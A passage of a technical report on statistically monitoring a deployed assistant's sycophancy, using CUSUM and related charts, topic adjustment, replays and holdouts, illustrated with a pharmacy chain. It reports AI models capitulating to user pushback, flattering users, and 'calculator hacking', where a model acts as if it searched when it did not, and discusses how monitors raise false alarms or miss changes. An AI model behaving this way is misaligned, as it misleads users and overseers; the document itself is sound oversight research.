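| Delay costs ten times as much, or changes are ten times as common | 28,000 | 10.2 | 910 | 420 |
| Capitulation rises only to 21% | 146,000 | 11.9 | 4,060 | 1,720 |
| Capitulation rises to 30% | 531,000 | 13.2 | 310 | 210 |

Getting a cost wrong by a factor of ten changes the detection delay by only about 200 conversations, or two days, so rough guesses are good enough. The size of the rise in deference affects the delay much more, because each conversation provides much less evidence of a small rise than of a large one.

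Setting the run length too long is safer than setting it too short. In the first row, a run length ten times the target would raise the expected cost by about 17%, while one a tenth of the target would raise it by about 84%.

The formula assumes that a change is equally likely at any time, but many changes arrive with updates. If they all came in the week after an update, *v* during that week would be about ten times its average. The chain could then lower the threshold by ln 10 ≈ 2.3 for the week and keep it higher the rest of the time.

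The cost of delay may also change while the fault lasts. Customers may notice a large change within days, as ChatGPT's users did with GPT-4o, and their complaints then limit how long the fault lasts. In other cases the harm compounds, for example if customers repeat the assistant's wrong advice to others. Halme and Koivunen describe Vincent Poor's CUSUM for delay costs that grow exponentially. It adds a small constant to every weight. If the daily harm doubled every 500 conversations, the constant would be ln 2/500 = 0.0014, raising the weight of a capitulation from 0.288 to 0.289.

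The approximation breaks down when false alarms are very cheap. If a false alarm cost a thousandth as much, the target run length would be about 280 conversations, or less than three days, and the chain might as well investigate on a fixed schedule.

### How a small baseline error ruins the guarantee

All these run lengths assume that the chain knows its baseline exactly. Suppose it designs its chart for a rate of 18%, with a guarantee of at least 100,000 conversations between false alarms, but the true rate has been 19% all along. In the betting game behind the guarantee, the average multiplier is then 0.19 × 1.333 + 0.81 × 0.927 = 1.004, so the gamblers' money grows on average even though the assistant hasn't changed.

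To find out what guarantee is left, the chain can raise both multipliers to a power *r* that makes the game fair again:

0.19 × 1.333ʳ + 0.81 × 0.927ʳ = 1

The solution is *r* = 0.6455, so the alarm threshold in the fair game is 100,000 to the power 0.6455, or about 1,700. This reduces the guarantee from almost three years of conversations to two and a half weeks.

The actual run length falls less than the guarantee does. The next table compares the guarantee with the approximate run length of a CUSUM tuned to give a false alarm every 100,000 conversations when the rate is 18%.

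| True baseline | Guaranteed run length | Approximate run length of the tuned CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 18.5% | 13,000 | 40,000 |
| 19% | 1,700 | 20,000 |
| 20% | 30 | 5,000 |

At 20%, the chain's chart would give a false alarm about every seven weeks, when it should give one every few years. With one real change every 50,000 conversations, about ten in eleven alarms would be false.

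A baseline that is too high slows detection. *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (Ross, Tasoulis and Adams, 2012) reports simulations of a rate that rose from 20% to 30%. A CUSUM designed for that change took 58 observations on average to detect it, while one designed for a rise from 30% to 40% took 484.

### How large the reference sample should be

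From a reference sample of *n* independent conversations, the chain can be 90% sure that the true rate is no more than 1.28 standard errors above its estimate. If it can tolerate an error of δ, it needs

*n* = 1.28² × *p*(1 − *p*)/δ²

where *p* is the baseline rate. An error of about 0.4 percentage points halves the tuned chart's run length. With *p* = 0.18 and δ = 0.004, *n* is about 15,000 conversations, or five months of data. If customers contribute several conversations each, the chain has to multiply this by the design effect. Keeping the guaranteed run length above 50,000 would take more than 80,000 conversations, because it leaves room for an error of only 0.17 points.

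Charts for rare events need especially large reference samples. In simulations, *The Unconditional Performance of Control Charts for Zero-Inflated Processes with Estimated Parameters* (2024) found that charts for counts that are mostly zero usually needed more than 1,000 reference observations to perform as designed, and that sometimes even 5,000 were not enough. A small sample may contain only zeros, which makes it impossible to estimate the baseline. The chain could face this problem if it kept a separate chart for its most dangerous questions.

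Raising the threshold is much quicker than waiting for more data. With 3,000 reference conversations, the standard error is 0.7 points, so the chain can be 90% sure that the true rate is below 18.9%. If it raises the tuned threshold from just under 7 to about 9, the chart keeps a run length of at least 100,000 for any rate up to that limit. The delay grows from about 530 to 720 conversations, but the two extra days are worth accepting to avoid four months of data collection.

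*Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods* (Gandy and Kvaløy, 2011) gives a general way to make this adjustment. The chain draws 3,000 conversations at random from its reference sample, allowing repeats, and calculates a new baseline from them. It then treats the original sample's rate as the true rate and works out how much higher the threshold would have to be to make up for the error in the new baseline. After repeating this many times, it raises the threshold by an amount that would have been enough in 90% of the trials. If conversations from the same day resemble one another, the chain should draw whole days instead.

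A common alternative adjusts the threshold so that the average run length across all possible reference samples meets the target. Gandy and Kvaløy show that this can leave more charts with frequent false alarms, because a few samples give extremely long run lengths that raise the average, and the adjustment can then lower the threshold. The chain has only one reference sample and will use it for months, so the average over other samples helps little. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* recommends stating the sample size and the probability with every guarantee. Here the guarantee would be a run length of at least 100,000 with 90% probability, based on 3,000 reference conversations.

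A new product may have no reference sample. For this case, Ross and colleagues offer a chart that estimates the baseline as it runs. After each observation, it splits the results so far at every possible point and tests whether the later part has a higher rate than the earlier part. When the rise from 20% to 30% came after 300 observations, this chart took 78 observations to detect it, compared with 59 for a CUSUM given both rates. When the rise came after only 50 observations, it took about 200.

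### Many charts at once

The pharmacy chain plans only a few charts, but a large AI provider might run 1,000, one for each combination of language, country and topic. If each chart gives a false alarm every 100 days, staff will get an average of ten false alarms a day. If one combination a week really changes, they will see about 70 false alarms for every real one.

The provider could make each chart stricter. For one false alarm every 100 days across the whole system, each chart needs an average run length of 100,000 days. This adds about ln 1,000 = 6.9 to every threshold. With the same evidence per conversation as in the pharmacy example, each chart would need about 610 more conversations to detect a change. Detection would take about six weeks longer in a segment with 100 graded conversations a week.

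The provider could instead limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of reported changes that are false. This share matters because five false alarms among 100 reports would waste little time, but staff would soon distrust the system if five of six reports were false. The provider might therefore want to keep this rate below 5%.

This goal conflicts with ordinary change detection. In *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2026) prove that any system with a finite average run length has a worst-case false discovery rate of 100%. If no segment ever changes and staff wait for the first alarm, it will eventually come, and every change it reports will be false. A longer average run length delays this alarm but does not prevent it.

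To keep the rate below 5% whenever staff choose to act, the system must have at least a 95% chance of never raising an alarm if nothing ever changes. This strict limit on false alarms, described in the previous section, makes late changes slow to detect. Halme and Koivunen describe methods that meet it by raising their thresholds over time. In one design that Dandapanthula and Ramdas analyse, detecting a change on day 1,000 may take about a million times as much evidence as on a chart with a constant threshold.

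### Error over patience

Dandapanthula and Ramdas propose a compromise called error over patience, which is the false discovery rate when staff act divided by the average time they wait before acting. They limit this ratio to a chosen level α in the worst case. If α is 0.05/400 per day, the false discovery rate is at most 5% for any rule under which staff act within 400 days, and at most 10% for rules that allow 800 days. Because the permitted error grows with time, the thresholds can stay constant, and late changes are no harder to detect than early ones.

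To meet this limit, the provider updates a Shiryaev–Roberts chart for each of its *N* segments once a day and ranks the segments by their current values. It then finds the largest number *r* for which the *r*th highest value is at least

*N*/(α × *r*)

and reports the top *r* segments. With *N* = 1,000 and α = 0.05/400, the threshold is 8,000,000/*r*. A segment on its own would need a value of eight million, but if 20 segments have values of at least 400,000, the provider can report them all. Several strong signals make it easier to report another, because one false alarm is then a smaller share of the total.

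Dandapanthula and Ramdas measured how much this protection slows detection by simulating 100 charts for 400 steps. When no series changed, ordinary Shiryaev–Roberts charts with a threshold of 8,000 raised at least one false alarm in 97% of runs, compared with 3% under the new rule. When 50 of the 100 series changed by half a standard deviation, the ordinary charts took an average of 68 steps to identify 80% of them, and the new rule took 77. When only ten changed, the ordinary charts took 61 steps and the new rule took 85.

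The provider may also add and remove segments as its customers change. The method in *Sequential Change Point Detection with FDR Control in Reconfigurable Sensor Networks* (Lee, Chen and Li, 2025) allows for this and limits the false discovery rate on every fixed date. That guarantee suits a list that staff receive every Monday, but it doesn't cover a report that goes out as soon as the first alarm appears. In Dandapanthula and Ramdas's simulations, an older method with a 5% limit on each fixed date gave a false first report in 91% of the runs in which nothing changed. Lee and colleagues' method gave a false alarm in about 6% of such runs.

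An update to a shared model often affects many segments at once, and a combined chart then usually raises the alarm sooner than separate charts. Halme and Koivunen describe a simple version that adds all the segments' CUSUM totals and compares the sum with one threshold. The provider should use a chart like this for its main alarm and the separate charts to locate the problem. The separate charts still need their own alarms to catch changes confined to one small segment.

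### Two alarm levels

The pharmacy chain can also shorten the delay by using two thresholds. When the total reaches the lower threshold, the chain grades more conversations, which doesn't interrupt anyone if the grading is automated. When the total reaches the higher one, staff investigate and decide how to respond.

Suppose the lower threshold is 4 and the upper one is about 8, as the cost rule suggests. The chain normally grades 100 conversations a day. Once the total reaches 4, the chain grades all 500 conversations a day in which customers dispute a correct answer, until the total either reaches 8 or falls back to zero. After a rise to 24%, the total takes about 280 conversations, or 2.8 days, to reach 4. The remaining 340 conversations take less than a day, so the alarm comes after about three and a half days instead of six.

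If nothing has changed, the total reaches 4 about every 5,400 conversations, or once in eight weeks. It then usually returns to zero after about 400 more conversations, which is less than a day of faster grading. Overall, the number of conversations graded rises by only about 6%. The higher alarm's average run length stays at about 282,500 conversations as long as the extra conversations are new, since grading the same transcripts again would add no independent evidence.

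Hospital monitors also separate urgent alarms from less urgent ones. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) studied 396,011 alarms from three Swedish emergency departments over two months in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*. Staff confirmed the most serious alarms after a median of 11 seconds and the less serious ones after 132. The median rose by one second for every 128 additional alarms an hour for the most serious alarms, but for every 4.8 for the less serious ones. Busy hours bring more alarms and less time to respond, so this doesn't prove that the additional alarms caused the delay. The data also don't show which alarms were false. Still, staff seem to keep responding quickly to the most serious alarms even when there are many others.

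*Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a review of drug alerts, reports that tiered systems have so far proved feasible in single-site studies, which is limited evidence that they reduce alert fatigue. The chain's lower alarm avoids much of that fatigue because staff don't have to respond to it. They should still check how often it goes off, since a warning every week instead of every eight weeks would suggest the baseline is too low.

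## Separating a change in the model from a change in its users

The risk of a flattering answer depends heavily on the topic. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined 37,657 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked for guidance, such as whether to take a job or what a tarot card means. An automated grader found sycophancy in 9% of them overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when the user pushed back and 9% when the user did not. Sycophancy here includes excessive praise and overconfident judgments based on one side of a story, as well as capitulation.

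When rates differ this much, the total can rise without any change in the model. Relationships made up 12% of the conversations, so at a rate of 25% they contributed 3.0 points of the 9.0% total. The other 88% contributed 6.0 points, which means their average rate was 6.0/0.88 = 6.8%. Suppose relationship conversations grow to 24% of traffic and no topic's rate changes. If the other topics shrink in proportion, the new total is

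0.24 × 25% + 0.76 × 6.8% = 11.2%

Collecting more data would not correct this. With two samples as large as Anthropic's, the rise would be about ten standard errors, so a chart of the total would raise an alarm and staff would look for a fault in a model that had not changed.

The overall rate also depends on how often users push back. They did so in 21% of relationship conversations and 15% of others, or about 16% overall. If that share doubled, the published rates imply that the overall rate would rise by about 1.4 points. This estimate is rough because the published figures don't match exactly. With pushback in 16% of conversations, rates of 18% with pushback and 9% without it average to 10.4%, but the published overall rate is 9%. Rounding explains only about one point of that gap.

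The mix of real traffic can shift within a few months. In its March Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) found that personal use grew from 35% to 42% of Claude.ai conversations between November 2025 and February 2026, while coursework fell from 19% to 12%. Student holidays explain part of the fall, and new sign-ups brought in more casual users. The mix also varies over the week. In the June edition (Anthropic, 2026), personal use was around 35% on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends.

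### Comparing the same topics

The simplest remedy is to stratify by topic, calculating a separate rate for each. In the example, the rate stays at 25% for relationships and 6.8% for everything else, so the overall rate rose only because the mix of topics changed.

Stratifying can also reveal an improvement that the total hides. Suppose an update lowers the relationship rate to 23% and the rate elsewhere to 6.5%, while relationship conversations still double their share. The total rises from 9.0% to 10.5%, although the model has become less sycophantic in both groups.

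To avoid the extra false alarms from many separate charts, an operator can combine the topic rates using a fixed mix, usually the one from the reference period. Demographers call this standardisation and use it to compare death rates in populations of different ages. Suppose relationship conversations double their share and their sycophancy rate also rises, from 25% to 30%. The ordinary total goes from 9.0% to 12.4%. At the old mix, it would be

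0.12 × 30% + 0.88 × 6.8% = 9.6%

The standardised rate has therefore risen by only 0.6 points. At the new mix, the same change in the model adds 1.2 points, because it affects twice as many conversations. Both figures are correct, but the size of the increase depends on the mix, so the operator should choose the reference mix before seeing the results. It should also check that every topic still has enough conversations. If coursework made up a fifth of the reference mix and students then left for the summer, a handful of conversations would get a fifth of the weight in the standardised rate.

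### Splitting a rise into a mix part and a rate part

In 1955 the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to divide the difference between two rates into a part due to composition and a part due to the rates within each group. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2023), in *Oaxaca-Blinder Meets Kitagawa*, set out the formula, which for two periods is

mix part = sum over topics of (new share − old share) × average of the old and new rates

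rate part = sum over topics of (new rate − old rate) × average of the old and new shares

In the first example, only the mix changes, so the mix part is the whole 2.2 points and the rate part is zero. In the next table, the relationship rate also rises to 30%.

| Topic | Share | Sycophancy rate | Mix part | Rate part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relationships | 12% → 24% | 25% → 30% | +3.3 points | +0.9 points |
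| Everything else | 88% → 76% | 6.8% → 6.8% | −0.8 points | 0 |
| Total | | 9.0% → 12.4% | +2.5 points | +0.9 points |

Almost three quarters of the rise comes from the mix. Kitagawa also gave a three-part version, which attributes 2.2 points to the mix alone, 0.6 to the rate alone and 0.6 to their interaction. The interaction exists because the higher rate applies to a larger group. The two-part version divides it equally between the mix and the rate.

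A topic can have a high sycophancy rate and still explain none of a rise in the overall rate. Spirituality had the highest rate in Anthropic's study, but it adds nothing to either part of the rise if its share and its rate both stay the same. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* makes the same distinction for poverty. Race may strongly predict who is poor, while a change in racial composition explains little of the change in the poverty rate between two years. The manual also extends the method to several factors at once, which here could be topic and kind of objection.

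The method needs only shares and rates, as Oaxaca and Sierminska point out, so an analyst can use it without access to individual records. An operator could delete the conversations and keep a small table of these shares and rates for each week.

The rate part is a residual that includes everything the chosen categories fail to capture. If more relationship conversations were about breakups, and the model had always been more sycophantic about breakups, the relationship rate would rise and the formula would count this as a rate change. Finer categories reduce the problem, but each soon has too few conversations for a precise estimate. If the pharmacy chain divided its 700 graded conversations a week into 40 combinations of topic and objection, each would have about 17 conversations, and a capitulation rate of 18% would have a standard error of nine percentage points.

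### A CUSUM with an expected rate for each conversation

A decomposition compares two finished periods, whereas a CUSUM has to adjust for the mix of users as each result arrives. *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts* (Steiner, Cook and colleagues, 2000) shows how to do this for hospital patients, using records of 6,994 operations at a British heart surgery centre. Within 30 days, 6.6% of the patients had died, but the risk estimated before surgery ranged from 2.5% to 86%, so an ordinary CUSUM would make any surgeon who took the most difficult patients look dangerous.

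They therefore made the weight of each outcome depend on the patient's expected death rate, estimated before the operation from factors such as age and kidney function. On a chart designed to detect a doubling of the odds of death, a death adds 0.67 to the total if the patient was in the lowest risk group, but only 0.26 if the patient had a high risk score of 50. Survival subtracts 0.02 for the low-risk patient and 0.43 for the high-risk one.

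The adjustment removed two misleading signals. Without it, the trainee surgeons' chart signalled around March 1995 that they were doing better than their colleagues, and an experienced surgeon's chart signalled a rise in deaths in late 1994. The trainees had operated on easier patients and the experienced surgeon on harder ones.

For the pharmacy chain, let *p* be the expected capitulation rate in a conversation. Let *R* be the odds ratio, the factor by which the chain wants to detect a rise in the odds. (The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.) The weights are

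capitulation: *w* = ln(*R*/(1 − *p* + *Rp*))

no capitulation: *w* = ln(1/(1 − *p* + *Rp*))

Suppose the assistant capitulates in 15% of graded conversations about medicines and 30% of those about general wellbeing, such as diet and sleep. If four fifths of the graded conversations concern medicines and the rest concern wellbeing, the overall baseline is 18%, as before. The earlier chart was designed to detect a rise from 18% to 24%, which multiplies the odds by 1.44, so *R* = 1.44 in the chain.

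| Topic | Expected rate | Weight of a capitulation | Weight of any other outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | 15% | +0.301 | −0.064 |
| Wellbeing | 30% | +0.241 | −0.124 |

Now suppose wellbeing conversations grow to two fifths of the total and the assistant stays the same. The overall rate rises to 21%. An ordinary CUSUM, tuned to give a false alarm every 100,000 conversations, would raise an alarm after about 2,000 conversations, or three weeks. The adjusted CUSUM would still run for about 90,000 conversations between false alarms, because its expected rate rises with the actual one.

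The adjustment barely slows detection. If the odds of capitulation rise by the full factor of 1.44 in both topics and the mix of topics stays the same, the adjusted chart takes about 540 conversations to detect the rise, compared with about 530 for the ordinary chart.

The betting argument also still works because each gambler's bet is fair at the expected rate for that conversation. A Shiryaev–Roberts chart with these weights therefore keeps its guarantee under any mix of conversations. The chain can give weekend conversations their own expected rate and avoid raising the ceiling for every conversation, which more than doubled the detection delay.

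The expected rates come from the reference period. With many combinations of topic and objection, a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds, works better than 40 separate rates. Steiner and colleagues fitted theirs to the first 2,218 operations and held it fixed. To check how much errors in the model could matter, they refitted it to 1,000 random resamples of those operations. Their conclusion about the trainees held up well. For the experienced surgeon, the upper end of the range briefly crossed the alarm threshold in mid-1995, so that result was less certain.

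### A year of rising rates in Claude conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) give the closest published example of this problem in a deployed assistant. They graded more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. The grades measured disempowerment potential, the risk of distorting what a user believes, values or does. The share of conversations with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%.

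The overall rate rose partly because the six topics with the highest rates all became more common. But the rates within those topics also rose, so the change in topics can't explain the whole trend.

The sharp rise came at about the time Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 were released, which makes a change in the model an obvious possible cause, but the rates climbed over several months instead of jumping at the release. Signs of vulnerability among users also became much more common. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether users were disclosing more about themselves or more vulnerable people had begun to leave ratings. They think several causes probably contributed to the rise.

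Rated conversations add another difficulty because people often rate an answer when the assistant has failed at a task. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 rated conversations involve such failures and 50 show disempowerment potential. If a better model halves the failures and nothing else changes, 750 rated conversations remain, and the share with disempowerment potential rises from 5% to 6.7%. Adjusting for topic would not remove this effect.

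The trend is weak evidence about capitulation because disempowerment potential includes writing someone's private messages for them as well as validating false beliefs, which resembles deference. Pushback was also rare in conversations where Claude passed moral judgement for the user. The study is still useful here because half a million graded conversations were not enough to separate the model's contribution to the trend from that of its users.

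### What adjustment cannot remove

An adjustment can correct only for differences that the operator records. Two weeks with identical topics may still have different proportions of new and experienced users. According to The Decoder, experienced Claude users are 8.7 percentage points less likely than new ones to simply give the assistant an instruction. If experienced users also object more skilfully, an influx of new users could lower the capitulation rate in every topic.

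Users can also learn what makes the assistant give in. If the chain's customers discover that writing "my doctor said it was fine" works, and tell others, capitulation will rise even if the assistant and the topics stay the same. Recording the kind of objection helps separate this from a change in the model if customers switch from one recorded kind to another, but not if they find a more effective wording of the same kind.

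Adding every available factor to the risk model would create the opposite problem, because adjusting for some factors, such as account age, can hide the change the chain wants to detect. Suppose memory makes the assistant more deferential to long-standing customers, and a growing share of customers have had accounts for over a year. The assistant will capitulate more often overall, but a chart adjusted for account age will stay flat because the risk model already predicts higher rates for these customers. The chain should leave account age out of the main adjustment and examine it separately.

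The factors also have to be based only on what came before the reply being graded. A grader that reads the whole transcript might label an objection "persuasive" because the assistant gave in to it. The risk model would then predict a capitulation wherever one had occurred. For the same reason, the chain can adjust for how many times the customer has objected so far, but not for the total length of the conversation.

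Steiner and colleagues describe a similar danger in surgery. The risk score they used omits the technical difficulty of a patient's arteries, partly because surgeons would have to judge it themselves and could inflate it until their results always looked better than expected. For the same reason, the team responsible for the assistant should not decide which conversations count as difficult.

### When a firmer assistant provokes more pushback

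Capitulation rates cover only conversations in which the user pushes back, and the assistant's behaviour affects which users do. A user has nothing to dispute if the assistant agrees from the start. If an update makes the assistant disagree more often, some users who would not have pushed back before will now do so, and their conversations will count towards the rate.

Early results from the University of Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab fit this picture. Anthropic (2026) reports that the lab studied Claude conversations from April and May 2026 and found that refusals and disagreement by Claude tended to occur alongside pushback from users. This is only an association, and users who are already argumentative might also draw more disagreement from Claude.

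The effect on the pharmacy chain's chart could be large. Suppose 500 customers a day dispute a correct answer and the assistant gives in to 90 of them, or 18%. An update then makes its answers blunter. The same 500 customers object and the assistant still gives in to 90, but 200 others who would previously have kept quiet now object too. They object only mildly, and the assistant gives in to 12 of them. The capitulation rate falls to 102 out of 700, or 14.6%, even though the assistant now abandons a correct answer for 12 more customers a day.

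A second chart, showing capitulations per 1,000 correct answers (including answers no one objected to), would rise in this case. It would also rise if customers became more argumentative, so the chain needs to read the two charts together.

Medical prediction systems have a closely related problem. The TREWS system estimates a patient's risk of septic shock, a life-threatening result of infection. When it predicts a high risk, clinicians are more likely to give antibiotics, which may prevent the shock and make a correct warning look false. A hospital could check the predictions only on patients who received no extra treatment, but most of them have a low predicted risk. This group also changes as clinicians come to trust the system more.

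Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity*, show that ignoring this selection can cause false alarms or delay a real one. They recommend comparing outcomes among patients with the same predicted risk instead of monitoring the overall error rate. This works under either of two conditions:

- Among patients with the same predicted risk and other recorded factors, the decision to treat is unrelated to what would have happened without treatment.
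- The decision is related to the outcome, but the resulting bias stays the same over time.

For the pharmacy chain, pushback corresponds to being left untreated, because it determines which cases the chain can observe. The chain can compare conversations with the same topic and kind of objection if the customers who object are typical of all customers in such conversations, or if any difference between the two groups stays constant. The second condition is more realistic, since people who object are rarely typical. But an update that changes the assistant's tone can violate it on the day the chain most needs a reliable comparison.

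Reweighting the data to represent the people who are missing may not solve this. Feng and colleagues tested such a method in simulations and gave it the true probability that each patient would go untreated. When clinicians trusted the system highly, the method detected none of the declines in accuracy, because almost no high-risk patients remained untreated. Some of an assistant's users also rarely object. ThePrint's *Asking Claude for health or legal tips?* (2026) reports that pushback occurred in only 7.9% of parenting conversations in the guidance study. A monitor would therefore have little evidence of how Claude responds when parents object.

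### Replaying conversations through the old version

The chain can avoid many of these problems by giving two versions of the assistant the same conversations. Its fixed probes already do this with scripted customers. To replay a recent live conversation, the chain cuts it just after the customer's first objection and has both the old and the current version write the next reply. Both versions then respond to the same customer, topic and wording, including any details the chain did not record.

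OpenAI researchers have used the same technique before releasing a new model to predict how it will behave. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, gave new models the openings of real ChatGPT conversations with older models and graded the next reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The study drew on about 1.3 million conversations. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release, the replays had predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time.

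To measure how much the conversations themselves mattered, they also ran GPT-5.4 in the same test environment on two sets of conversations, one from its own period in service and one from GPT-5.2's. For the kind of misbehaviour that differed most, the rate on one set was about 2.5 times the rate on the other.

The chain could fill in a similar table with two versions and two months of conversations. The figures here are illustrative capitulation rates.

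| | March conversations | June conversations |
|---|---|---|
| March version | 18% | 21% |
| June version | 20% | 24% |

The difference down each column is the effect of the version, which is two points on March's conversations and three on June's. The difference across each row is the effect of the conversations, which is three or four points depending on the version. Averaging the two estimates of each effect, as Kitagawa did, attributes 2.5 of the six points to the version and 3.5 to the conversations.

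Replaying the same conversations is also more precise than comparing separate samples. Suppose the chain runs 700 June conversations through both the March and June versions. Only the June version gives in in 60 of them, and only the March version does in 39. The difference is 21/700, or three percentage points, with a standard error of 1.4 points. Two separate samples of 700 would give a standard error of 2.2 points.

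All four results should come from the same test environment and the same version of the grader. In the OpenAI study, differences between the replay environment and the live product caused most of the largest errors. One forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. If the chain compared replays of the old version with live results from the new one, a gap like this could look like a change in deference.

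### Where a replay stops being realistic

A replay is only reliable up to the first reply that differs from the original. Suppose the live assistant gave in and agreed that ibuprofen and naproxen could be taken together, and the customer then wrote, "Great, I'll take both tonight." If the old version doesn't give in during the replay, that message no longer makes sense. Nobody knows what the customer would have written instead, so the replay has to stop there.

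It would therefore miss capitulations that take several objections. In the earlier example, with rates of 10%, 6% and 4% for successive objections, the first objection accounted for 20 of 26 expected capitulations in the first week and 20 of 33 in the second, when customers were more persistent. A version that rarely gives in to a first objection but often gives in to later ones would look less deferential in the replays than it is in use.

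The chain can cut the same conversation at several points and replay each later objection separately. But a customer objects to the same answer a third time only if the live version kept that answer after the first two objections, so the later objections come from conversations in which that version was already resisting pushback. These conversations also contain the live version's arguments, which the other version receives as its own earlier replies.

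Earlier replies can influence the result even at the first objection. Anthropic tested new Claude models by giving them real conversations in which an older Claude model had been sycophantic. Claude tends to stay consistent within a conversation, which makes it harder for the new model to change direction. Claude Opus 4.7 still had half the sycophancy rate of Opus 4.6 on relationship questions, but the comparison shows how the models behave after sycophantic replies rather than their normal behavior. Limiting the chain to conversations in which both versions would have given much the same first answer can reduce this effect.

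Another language model could play the customer after the first changed reply. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful gain from simulating several turns, but they were predicting many kinds of misbehaviour, most of which don't depend on repeated pressure from the user. The extra turns probably matter more for capitulation, and so does the risk that the simulated customer is more stubborn or more logical than a real one.

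Replays also need the information the assistant had at the time, such as the customer's stored memory and the results of any stock lookup. If the chain uses today's memory with March's conversations, it will mix the effect of the newer memory with the effect of the version.

### Keeping some users on the old version

A holdout avoids invented or mismatched replies. When the chain introduces an update, it leaves a random tenth of its customers on the old version. Both groups experience the same holidays and news stories, and both can learn tricks from the same online forum. Because the assignment is random, unrecorded differences between customers should balance out, so a lasting difference in results is probably due to the version.

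Simply comparing the weeks before and after a release is much weaker. In the GPT-5 series, Williams and colleagues found that the typical variation in misbehaviour rates during one model's deployment was greater than the typical change between that model and the next. Edits to system prompts and other settings contributed to the variation, so not all of it came from users.

The chain should assign versions by customer rather than by conversation, because memory and habits carry over between visits. It should also compare capitulations per customer, not only per objection, because the customers who later object may differ between the groups even if the groups were comparable when assigned. In the example of the blunter update, the rate per objection would fall from 18% to 14.6%, while a count across all customers would correctly show more lost answers under the new version.

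With 500 disputed answers a day, a tenth of the customers would provide about 350 a week. If the chain grades all of these and 700 a week from everyone else, a single comparison needs about ten days of data to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 18% to 24%. Detecting a rise to 21% would take about six weeks, or longer if the same customers object repeatedly.

A holdout can also miss changes that affect both groups. If stored memories are making both versions more deferential, the difference between them may stay at zero while both rates rise. To measure the effect of memory, the chain would need another random group with memory switched off. If an update corrects dangerous medical errors, keeping customers on the old version to improve the statistics would be hard to justify. Providers also retire old models, which limits how long any holdout can last. An operator that can't run a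 holdout could store a few thousand conversations, with permission, and replay them through both versions before the provider retires the old one.

OpenAI's A/B tests of the GPT-4o update already had the random groups that a holdout requires, but no measure of sycophancy.

### When a rise caused by the mix still matters

When a change in the mix of questions causes the rise, more people still receive deferential answers. If a larger share of wellbeing questions raises the pharmacy chain's capitulation rate from 18% to 21%, then at 500 disputes a day, 15 more customers a day lose a correct answer. It doesn't help them that the assistant would have done the same in January.

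The chain should therefore chart the unadjusted rate separately and apply its absolute limits to that rate. It should use the adjusted CUSUM to decide whether to suspect a change in the model, not to justify accepting a total that has become too high.

Anthropic concentrated its training on relationship conversations because of the total number that were sycophantic, about 1,130 in the sample. Spirituality had a higher sycophancy rate, the highest of any topic at 38%, but ThePrint reports that it made up under 5% of guidance conversations, which means fewer than about 715 sycophantic ones. If the number of spiritual questions tripled and the rate stayed the same, spirituality could produce more sycophantic conversations than relationships, even with an unchanged model.

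The severity of capitulations matters as well as their number. If customers start asking more about drug interactions, the chain's capitulation rate could fall, because the assistant gives in less often on medicines than on wellbeing, even as more customers are put in danger. The chain can account for this by weighting each capitulation by how serious the wrong advice could be and plotting the total.

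The operator can sometimes influence the mix. Sharma and colleagues suggest that new models may change who uses Claude and how they behave. The pharmacy chain could have the same effect by advertising its assistant as a wellness coach. The resulting rise in capitulation would count as a change in users in every calculation above, even though the chain's own decision would have caused it.

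## After an alarm: finding the cause, responding and restarting the chart

When the pharmacy chain's chart raises an alarm, staff know that the measured capitulation rate has probably risen, but not why. The cause could be the grader, the customers, the chain's own settings or the provider's model, and each calls for a different response. Returning to an older model, for example, would not fix a faulty grader.

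### The order of checks

| Check | Result that points to this cause | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Data pipeline and grader | The grader labels frozen transcripts differently, or conversations are missing or duplicated | Frozen labels are stable, and people agree with the grader on new transcripts as often as before |
| User mix | The rise disappears once expected rates reflect the new mix | The rise remains within each topic and kind of objection |
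| Configuration: system prompt, memory, reasoning effort, routing | Restoring one old setting removes the rise on the same conversations | The rise remains with every old setting restored |
| Model weights | An older dated version capitulates less on the same conversations with the same settings | Both versions capitulate equally often |

Staff first check the pipeline, the software that collects, samples and grades conversations, because every later check relies on its output. They check the user mix next because the chain already has the data. They check settings before weights because the chain can restore a setting within minutes but cannot inspect its provider's model. Chishti and colleagues note that an outsider may be unable to tell new weights from a changed safety policy, a change to the servers or ordinary randomness. Unless an older version is still available for comparison, staff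 can identify the weights as the cause only by ruling out the other explanations.

Pipeline faults can also hide a rise in deference for a long time. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for eleven months. According to *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary on the company's disclosure, the setting that disabled the filter also disabled its log, so there was no record of what it would have flagged. The chain should therefore check its pipeline on a schedule as well as after alarms.

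Staff should change one setting at a time when checking them. Anthropic did this with its coding assistant in April 2026, removing lines from the system prompt and running a wider set of evaluations than before. After one evaluation showed a 3% drop, Anthropic removed the instruction to keep answers short, which had passed several weeks of internal testing. Staff should also check the rest of the list after finding one cause, because several causes can overlap.

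### Dating the change

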